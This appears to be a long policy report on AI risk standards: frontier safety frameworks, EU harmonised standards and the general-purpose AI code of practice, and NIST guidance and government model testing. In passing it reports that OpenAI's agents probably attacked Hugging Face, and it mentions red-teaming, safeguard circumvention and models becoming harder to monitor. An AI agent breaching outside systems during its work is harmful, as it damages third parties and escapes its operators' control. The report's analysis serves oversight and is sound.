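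According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers at the Denver conference examined how capability thresholds and threat modelling could stand in for evidence that does not yet exist. Threat modelling means working out how a particular kind of attacker could get from using a model to causing harm. In the calculation above, the threshold would limit the change in each person's chance of success, and the threat model would set out the other assumptions, including the number of people who try. This approach is reasonable under uncertainty, provided that the developer writes the assumptions down, because the threshold limits only one factor and readers would otherwise have to guess the rest.

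Guide 51 also ranks ways of reducing risk, which doesn't require estimating probabilities. Inherently safe design comes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. For biological misuse, this order would favour keeping dangerous material out of the training data over filtering the model's answers, and filtering over warnings. Ranking warnings last makes particular sense here, because a warning won't deter someone who intends to cause harm.

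### What a committee could settle now

In a 2026 literature review, Ziosi and colleagues sorted the open problems of frontier AI risk management by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, others arise where new practices conflict with established risk management, and the rest are failures to carry out what most experts already accept. The review proposes no solutions, and it leaves out reporting, monitoring and consultation to keep the task manageable. But the classification is useful to a standards committee because it separates out the scientific disagreements, which the committee cannot settle by voting.

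Failures of implementation are the easiest for a committee to deal with. Developers already publish documents that describe a model's intended uses and limitations, but the review found that they do so unevenly and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A standard could simply require the list. It could also require developers to:

- give enough staff and money to those who manage the risks, and separate them from those who oversee the work
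- state in advance which results would lead to release, more safeguards, a delay or an end to development
- repeat the comparison with the threshold after applying safeguards
- record how they combined the results of different tests.

None of this needs new science, and some frameworks already contain parts of it. Meta's, for example, linked its thresholds directly to a decision to release a model, withhold it or stop development.

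A committee is competent to settle the frameworks' conflicts with established risk management. It could adopt the definition of risk in Guide 51 and require developers who use marginal risk to name the baseline. It would also have to decide whether the frameworks need to meet the expectations of older standards. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's response to plans for a testing standard, calls the frameworks a "novel risk management instrument" whose test procedures differ significantly from those for other AI. Participants in Denver thought that frontier AI raises new questions but that risk assessment is a well-established practice. If the frameworks are an application of established practice, developers should have to justify their thresholds as medical device manufacturers do, but a committee might excuse them from doing so if the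 frameworks are something new.

The Forum has a point about testing, since a general-purpose model, unlike a medical device, has no defined purpose. But the novelty of a risk does not seem to excuse a company from justifying its limit. If anything, readers need the reasons more when there is no long record of accidents to rely on.

Researchers have no accepted way to convert a test score into the probability of an attack. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, according to the review, because what a model can do depends on the instructions, tools and other software people use with it. If a committee put a number on these risks, the standard would rest on a guess. The committee could instead require developers to state their own estimate, how uncertain it is and what evidence would change it.

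The speakers in Denver also considered how abstract a standard must be to last. A requirement to explain a threshold will probably outlast any particular threshold, but a standard that is too abstract will add little to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who writes the rules, and who accepts the risk

The project risks letting developers write their own rules. They wrote the frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* aims to refine the concept and establish best practices for it. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, welcomed the project in ANSI's announcement and chaired the panel on it in Denver. INCITS operates under a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. If the committee starts from the companies' texts and a government then cites the resulting standard, developers could satisfy the law by doing what they had already chosen to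 do.

This can happen without bad faith. People describing good practice tend to describe their own, and a developer is unlikely to propose a test that its own models would fail.

Supporters of the project can reply that the developers have the relevant knowledge, because they have run the evaluations and seen which safeguards users got around. Their frameworks also contain several useful practices that the ISO standards lacked. Several frontier developers were largely absent from the international committees, and a committee with none might well write requirements that no one could carry out.

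ANSI's procedure also offers some protection. The panel in Denver included a NIST scientist and a researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, along with a Microsoft director, and the rule on balance should prevent developers from outvoting everyone else. But the rule applies only to seats, and much of the influence in a committee comes from writing the drafts. Large companies can spare far more staff time for this than civil society organisations can. Outsiders also find it hard to dispute a developer's claim that a test is impracticable, because the developer usually has the only relevant data.

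The argument from knowledge is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A developer may know better than anyone how far its model helps a novice, but that gives it no special insight into how much danger the public should have to bear. Under the company frameworks, managers make this decision. In Microsoft's framework, for instance, one factor in the decision to release a model was whether its marginal benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The company making that judgment receives much of the benefit, while the victims of an epidemic might never have used its product.

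In aviation, the US regulator published the limit on catastrophic failures and is accountable to the government for it. A balanced INCITS committee would have more legitimacy than a single company, but its members would still be unelected volunteers who paid a fee to join. The committee's role would be easier to justify if it specified how developers must measure, justify and disclose their limits, and left legislators and regulators to decide how high those limits should be.

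The first public draft will give some evidence of whose interests prevailed. The Oxford-led comparison found that the five companies had mostly not provided information such as the reasons for their thresholds or how test results relate to real harm. If the draft requires this information, the committee will have done more than copy the companies' frameworks, but a draft that requires only that a threshold exist will have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

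## European harmonised standards and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The planned American standard would bind nobody until a customer, a court or a government chose to rely on it. The European Union, by contrast, began with a law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and imposes duties on companies. European standards are meant to show companies how to comply, but they cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. A code of practice written outside the standards bodies covers the most capable models.

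### How a standard earns a presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have typically stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission describes the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard, checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A firm may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, though this usually involves more work and less certainty.

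Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, now has a cited standard. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to run a quality management system.

1. The Act lists what the system must cover, including test procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not specify how to organise any of this.
2. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. It also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 would do, but decided that the international standard understood risk differently from the Act and had a different overall objective. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore brings no presumption under Article 17.
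3. JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafted a new standard, EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it applies to providers of AI systems in any sector.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.
5. The Commission reviewed it. The checklist for such reviews asks, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026.
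6. The maker of the hiring software sets up the system that EN 18286 describes. When its legal duties begin, in December 2027, the authorities will presume that it complies with Article 17.

The presumption covers only that article. Complying with EN 18286 does not establish that the software ranks applicants accurately (Article 15) or that the training data were suitable (Article 10).

The Act lets providers of most of the high-risk systems it lists by use, including hiring software, assess their own compliance. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a cited standard can reduce outside scrutiny as well as uncertainty. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full can choose to assess itself, while one that has not must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

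### The record of JTC 21

The committee has missed its deadlines by a wide margin. A Council of the European Union timeline gives the dates of the two requests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds numerous problems |
| Second quarter of 2025 | A new request moves the deadline to August 2026 |
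| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | The draft on risk management goes out for enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The first request came more than a year before the AI Act was published, so the committee's experts began work on the details of a law whose text could still change. By April 2025 the standards bodies expected to finish only in 2026, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission's review had found that the drafts had the wrong level of technical detail, and that their scope and the way they fitted together needed work.

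The October 2025 measures shortened the usual procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, there would be no formal vote, and comments from the enquiry could be addressed only in the next version of the standard.

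CEN-CENELEC defended this shortcut as an exceptional and temporary way to balance speed with consensus. But a text could still go to the Commission with a serious gap that a consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but this would cause the delay that the shortcut was supposed to prevent.

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, EN 18286 was the first standard the Commission cited for the AI Act. It was apparently still the only one. The standard on risk management, a subject at least as important, was a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (2026) to national members for enquiry.

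### The Omnibus and the new dates

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or credit. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the AI Act originally provided.

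The late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Omnibus's recitals, which explain its purpose, also list late guidance and the failure to set up national authorities and assessment arrangements in time. Even if the standards had been on time, some countries would have had nobody to supervise the law. The recitals also cite the cost to companies, and the Omnibus as a whole was meant to reduce regulatory burdens.

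The Act could have applied without the missing standards, because providers could have shown compliance in other ways. Legislators judged that this would be too expensive and that countries would apply the rules unevenly. A volunteer committee's failure to deliver optional standards therefore helped to delay a binding law.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, or on the present dates at the latest. That would have given companies with experts on the committee a reason to work slowly. The final version has fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises businesses not to count on a further extension if standards are late again.

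The delay will also have a lasting effect on some systems, because a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

### A separate path for frontier models

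None of these duties is meant to stop AI from helping someone make a weapon. The high-risk rules mostly depend on what a provider intends its system to do, and no provider intends its chatbot to help with bioterrorism. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

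The Act allows harmonised standards for these duties too, but the Commission has not requested any. Its two requests to CEN and CENELEC cover only high-risk systems, as does a further request that the Omnibus requires it to make. In the meantime, providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

Independent experts wrote the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) for the Commission's AI Office, with comments from more than a thousand participants, including developers and civil society organisations. They took about ten months and missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks, but they were still much faster than JTC 21. They did not need the agreement of national standards bodies or a formal vote, and they could borrow from the safety frameworks that developers had already published.

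### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. This last chapter covers mostly the same topics as a company's own frontier safety framework, but adds duties towards a regulator.

A signatory must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. It then defines risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. For biological misuse, one tier might be the ability to explain published methods to a novice, and the next the ability to guide that novice through a laboratory procedure. The signatory must decide which levels of risk are acceptable,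 justify the decision and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead with the model.

The evaluations must match the state of the art. Possible methods include question sets, red teaming and trials that measure how much the model helps human volunteers. Testers must also draw as much capability out of the model as a realistic attacker could, since a model that refuses a simple request may comply with a more skilful one.

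Qualified independent evaluators must normally take part, with two exceptions. A provider can proceed without them if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, another that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter for biological weapons, because few organisations have both the expertise and permission to handle the material.

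The provider must normally send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, giving the results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The Office does not have to approve the report before launch.

After a serious incident, the provider has to report quickly. The time limits run from when it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
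- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its technical report on the incident. If the reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI should have sent the AI Office a first report by 25 July.

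Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code does not set a limit on uplift, so a developer that accepts 10 percentage points and one that accepts 40 could both sign it. But each would have to explain its limit to the AI Office, which could compare the explanations and ask the second developer why it accepts four times as much uplift. That is an advantage if the Office has people who can judge the answer.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

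Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the code of practice, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developers were on the Commission's list of signatories that August.

Companies that have not signed the code have the same duties under the Act. They must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, and can expect more questions about how they do it. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

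Signing the code still gives a company less legal protection than conforming to a cited standard. The Omnibus's recitals state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. The Commission may accept that a company has followed the code and still find that it has broken the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code through an implementing act, a kind of binding EU decision. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

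This arrangement is sensible while the science is unsettled. If a harmonised standard named a particular test of biological knowledge and the test proved too easy, companies could keep claiming the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew or restricted the citation. Under the code, the duty to use state-of-the-art methods changes as the methods do. However, a provider and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is, and it is then up to the Office to challenge the provider.

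### The Commission's powers and their use

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and Legal 500 notes that the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

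A model usually reaches the public inside a product such as a chatbot. The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most such products if the same corporate group makes both the product and the model. The Office can inspect the company, make the company's promises to improve legally binding and, if the company refuses to cooperate, impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The Office must publish its decisions on fines and binding promises.

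So far, the Commission appears to have used the mildest of its powers. According to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

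These questions are useful, and it would be odd to start with a fine. But in an open letter that Uuk also summarises, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell call on the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They add that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify, for instance, how much computing power a provider used and what its evaluations found.

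The letter identifies a weakness in the system. A provider that understates its training computation may escape the duties on systemic risk, and one that runs a weak test may honestly report a reassuring result. The Commission has the legal power to check both claims, but its ability to do so depends on staff, equipment and access to people who understand weapons.

### Private authors and public law

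Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It objects to who attends the meetings and also questions what private bodies should decide at all.

Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified men and 9 per cent of qualified women. A committee that sets a maximum gap between these error rates is deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If it only requires the provider to measure and justify the gap, the provider decides. Parliament and the governments have the best claim to make this decision, but they did not put a number in the Act.

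The case law gives the objection some support. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute about crushed stone in a building, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because the Commission closely supervises the process. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the drafting must therefore be open and accountable, as other EU lawmaking is supposed to be.

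In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, and could refuse to cite a standard that fell short of the law. Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it. If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission would reconsider writing its own "common specifications", which the Act allows. But it said it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements.

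These safeguards should catch a standard that contradicts the Act. They are less useful where the Act sets no figure, because a reviewer then has nothing to compare a 3-point gap with.

The evidence on attendance is mixed. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had experts in all of the committee's working groups. The EU helps fund such participation through grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the European Trade Union Confederation for their standards work in all fields.

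The Commission also cited a questionnaire according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is hard to check because the results are on a platform closed to outsiders and the Commission has no official figures of its own. "Independents" might include consultants with industry clients, and the complaint asked for those clients to be named. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. The Commission replied, correctly, that technical standards need industry expertise, but the public could better judge industry's influence if it knew who the experts worked for.

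In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The code of practice avoids part of this objection, because its drafters worked for a public authority and the list of signatories is public. The harder part remains, because the developer still proposes how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable, and the law contains no figure against which the AI Office could check the proposal.

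### Paying to read the rules

A citizen who wants to know what EN 18286 requires of an employer's software supplier will probably have to buy the standard. CEN-CENELEC's sales page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sells it as a download. Standards bodies defend such charges on the grounds that sales help fund their work. The price is negligible for a large company, but it is an obstacle for a rejected job applicant or a small charity trying to find out what the law expects.

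*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (2024) concerned access to several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people must be able to see the law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. It maintains that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

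By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 has been subject to disclosure since it was cited in October 2026. The ruling gives the public a way to obtain the text, but it does not require the standards bodies to stop selling it. It is less useful to people who want to influence a standard, because they need the drafts while they can still be changed. They can comment during the public enquiry, but under the measures of October 2025 their comments may affect only the next version.

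The code of practice is free to read, but the documents that would show how a company applies it are less accessible. The AI Office receives the full framework and model reports, while the public gets summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

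## NIST's voluntary guidance and testing

NIST, the standards institute within the US Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance for companies and tests the models of developers that agree to be tested. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand documents from developers or fine them.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, it is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions:

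- **Govern:** the organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will tolerate.
- **Map:** it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** it tests the system and keeps track of the risks.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to deal with first, and deals with them.

Governing covers everything the organisation does with AI, while the other functions apply to particular systems and stages. For a model that knows a lot about virology, mapping should identify bioterrorism as a possible misuse. Measuring would estimate how much the model could help an attacker, and managing might involve adding a filter or delaying release. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own limit on risk, but NIST issues no certificate and does not check who follows the framework.

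NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular field. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a July 2024 profile on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure.

NIST is still revising the framework, according to its website. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They argued that it gave everyone a common language and that companies had invested heavily in using it. The quoted parts of their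 letter do not oppose the deletions, so the associations and the White House may disagree less than it seems.

The deletions would make little difference to weapons risks, which the framework handles through the same four functions as any other risk. But the episode shows that government guidance is vulnerable to changes in policy. A White House plan was enough to reopen this text, whereas an ISO standard changes only after national bodies vote. The associations' letter also shows that a voluntary framework lasts partly because companies that have built their procedures around it do not want to rebuild them.

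### NIST AI 800-1

NIST's guidance on weapons is in a separate document, NIST AI 800-1. Its second public draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to produce. It also covers models that could easily be modified to pose such a threat and models with safeguards against doing so.

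The draft has seven objectives, each with suggested practices and examples of the records a developer could keep.

| Objective | Example of a practice |
|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse | List likely attackers and their methods before training the model |
| Plan to manage the risk | Decide which safeguards each expected capability would need |
| Protect the model from theft, if necessary | Limit which employees can reach the weights |
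| Measure the risk | Test the model's capabilities and try to get round its safeguards |
| Mitigate the risk before release | Delay or restrict a release if the safeguards are inadequate |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | Promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith |
| Disclose practices | Publish the methods and results of evaluations, except where this would help attackers |

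The draft does not seem to have been finalized. The institute consulted on a first version in the summer of 2024 and on the second until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends at that deadline. Part of the draft's mandate came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked within days of the draft's release. NIST (2026) continued the series in March with NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. A developer can still follow the 2025 draft, but a contract that cited it would rely on a text that NIST had never approved.

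### What the draft asks about chemical and biological weapons

One appendix applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse, and another covers cyberattacks. No appendix covers nuclear or radiological weapons, although the introduction mentions both. The secrecy around nuclear weapons may be the reason.

Suppose a developer plans a model with more knowledge of virology than any on the market. Before training it, the developer should write "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model, what steps the attacker would have to take, where the model would help and what harm could follow. The draft suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

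For each, the developer considers the barriers an attacker would face. A technical barrier might be a failed experiment that the attacker cannot diagnose, and an operational barrier might be buying equipment. The draft also includes motivational barriers, such as the belief that the project is too difficult. This addition is useful because a model that makes the work look manageable could increase the number of people who try, as well as each person's chance of success.

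Testing starts with cheap methods such as question sets. If these can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer moves on to more expensive ones. The best evidence usually comes from laboratory trials of uplift. For safety, participants in these trials might make a harmless virus technically similar to a dangerous one. The draft recommends looking closely at the most successful participants, since a few of them could be a serious risk even if the average improvement is small. A developer without a laboratory can use simpler tests to compare its model with an existing one whose risks are better understood. If tests give conflicting results, the developer should err on the side of caution.

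The developer then chooses safeguards. It could remove data on viruses and toxins from the training material, but the model might infer some of the missing knowledge from other biology, and someone who stole the model could train it on the removed data. The developer could also give different users different levels of access. General help with scientific literature might require a basic identity check, while detailed laboratory assistance might also require proof that the user works for a recognised institution. Capabilities with hardly any legitimate use would be highly restricted. The draft also encourages developers to help DNA suppliers strengthen their screening of orders, a field in which NIST has its own role.

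Under the guidance, a developer should consider changing or delaying the release if the remaining risk is too high. The recommendation on theft is firmer. A developer that depends on secrecy to control misuse should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk increases.

This guidance is far more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. The appendix contains good arguments for doubting that a multiple-choice quiz measures laboratory success, which an auditor could use. But the developer still compares the remaining risk with its own tolerance. It also counts only the risk added beyond a baseline that includes existing models, so a series of small increases could pass one by one.

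No test of a model can show how many people want to build a biological weapon. The draft partly addresses this problem by having developers contribute what they know about the model, and government agencies what they know about attackers and how likely they are to try. No industry consortium could supply the information about attackers, which is probably the best argument for having a government body do this work. But the approach depends on the agencies' willingness to share sensitive information, and a small developer without contacts in government would still have to guess at the threat.

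### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

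The centre's duties have changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them voluntary testing agreements and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. But the centre must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and work for US "dominance" of international standards. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five focus areas for the centre, none devoted to misuse for weapons: the adoption of AI in the United States, the international adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

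A body can promote an industry and also test its products. But if an important American model did badly in a test, publishing the result would serve the centre's duty to test models and hurt its duty to promote the industry.

### Testing by agreement

The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

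Developers often give the centre a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. This lets the testers find out what the model can do if someone gets round the safeguards, which is hard to learn from the public version. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. However, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified testing of cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409.

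NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the tests. If the testers find that a model helps novices make a chemical weapon, they can tell the developer and other agencies, but the centre cannot stop the release. A developer could also decline to renew its agreement. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing that they could not easily buy, and they would rather hear of a serious flaw before launch than after.

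Government purchasing could put more pressure on them. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that the two would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. At the same time the GSA was consulting on a contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' systems for safety, bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". The announcement did not connect the clause with CAISI. If the government adopts the clause, though, a supplier that refuses a test will risk losing the contract. These evaluations assess whether a system is fit for government work, so a good result would not necessarily mean the model is safe to sell to the public.

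In July 2026 NIST also opened a testing platform, AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that NIST withholds from developers. A high score is therefore better evidence of ability than one on a public benchmark, though secret questions can become saturated too. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects. Genomics scores are only indirect evidence of weapons risk, because a model that interprets DNA data well may or may not be able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

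### Supplying drafts to the standards bodies

NIST also tries to influence formal standards by writing first drafts of them. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST chooses a topic after consulting the public, publishes a concept paper and then a draft, and revises the draft in response to comments. It then submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal.

An ISO or American committee would still have to accept the proposal under its own rules, and its experts could then rewrite it. The advantage is that the committee would start with a detailed text, and people who can't attend years of meetings would already have had a chance to comment on it.

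The pilot project has two topics. The first, public documentation for models and datasets, reached an initial draft in July 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. The second, testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. NIST launched the project's web page in March 2025, so one initial draft took about 16 months, and no standards body had yet started work on it.

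Neither draft will define a test for dangerous capabilities. The one on testing will be a general framework and will not focus on specific methods. NIST AI 200-2, a separate draft published in August, takes a similar approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations. A group on chemical and biological security in NIST's consortium of outside organisations, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium, is closer to the subject of weapons. But its task, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, is to share insights on measurement, while a different group works on the zero draft.

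NIST can move faster when it does not need a consensus. On 16 October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The agencies had a head start because Raunak and Cihon had described the problem at a NIST workshop in May, in *AI Incident Management* (2026).

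### Have safety institutes supplied the technical content?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that bodies like the AI Safety Institute were well placed to fill gaps in international standards. They employ technical experts, have the credibility of a government institution, already cooperate internationally and can convene domestic companies and researchers. They also do not rely on income from selling standards. The ISO/IEC committee on AI, by contrast, depends on its members for proposals and usually revises a standard only every five years.

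The paper discussed three groups of countries that could cooperate. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement by ten mostly Western and Asian countries and the EU, would be quick and expert but have little legitimacy elsewhere. The paper described them as best suited to sensitive matters such as safety thresholds for frontier models. A group that also included China might agree on plans for responding to incidents. The full ISO/IEC committee would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and short of expertise, so the paper suggested it for subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as shared methods for interpreting models.

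In 2024 the paper called the institutes' involvement in standards "fairly limited so far". The American evidence suggests this is still true for standards on dangerous capabilities. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is the sort of technical content the paper described, but it is still in draft. The zero drafts follow the proposed route into the standards bodies, but they cover less sensitive subjects. The American project on frontier risks draws on the companies' own frameworks.

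The plan for common safety thresholds has also become harder to carry out. It depended on the institutes of friendly countries wanting to agree on limits, but CAISI now has instructions to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome. CAISI could still share test methods with its counterparts, since two governments can use the same test and set different limits.

### Money, leadership and the White House

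CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki, gives the same figure for the institute's first budget in March 2024. If the wiki is right, the budget has not grown while the number of companies with agreements has risen from two to five.

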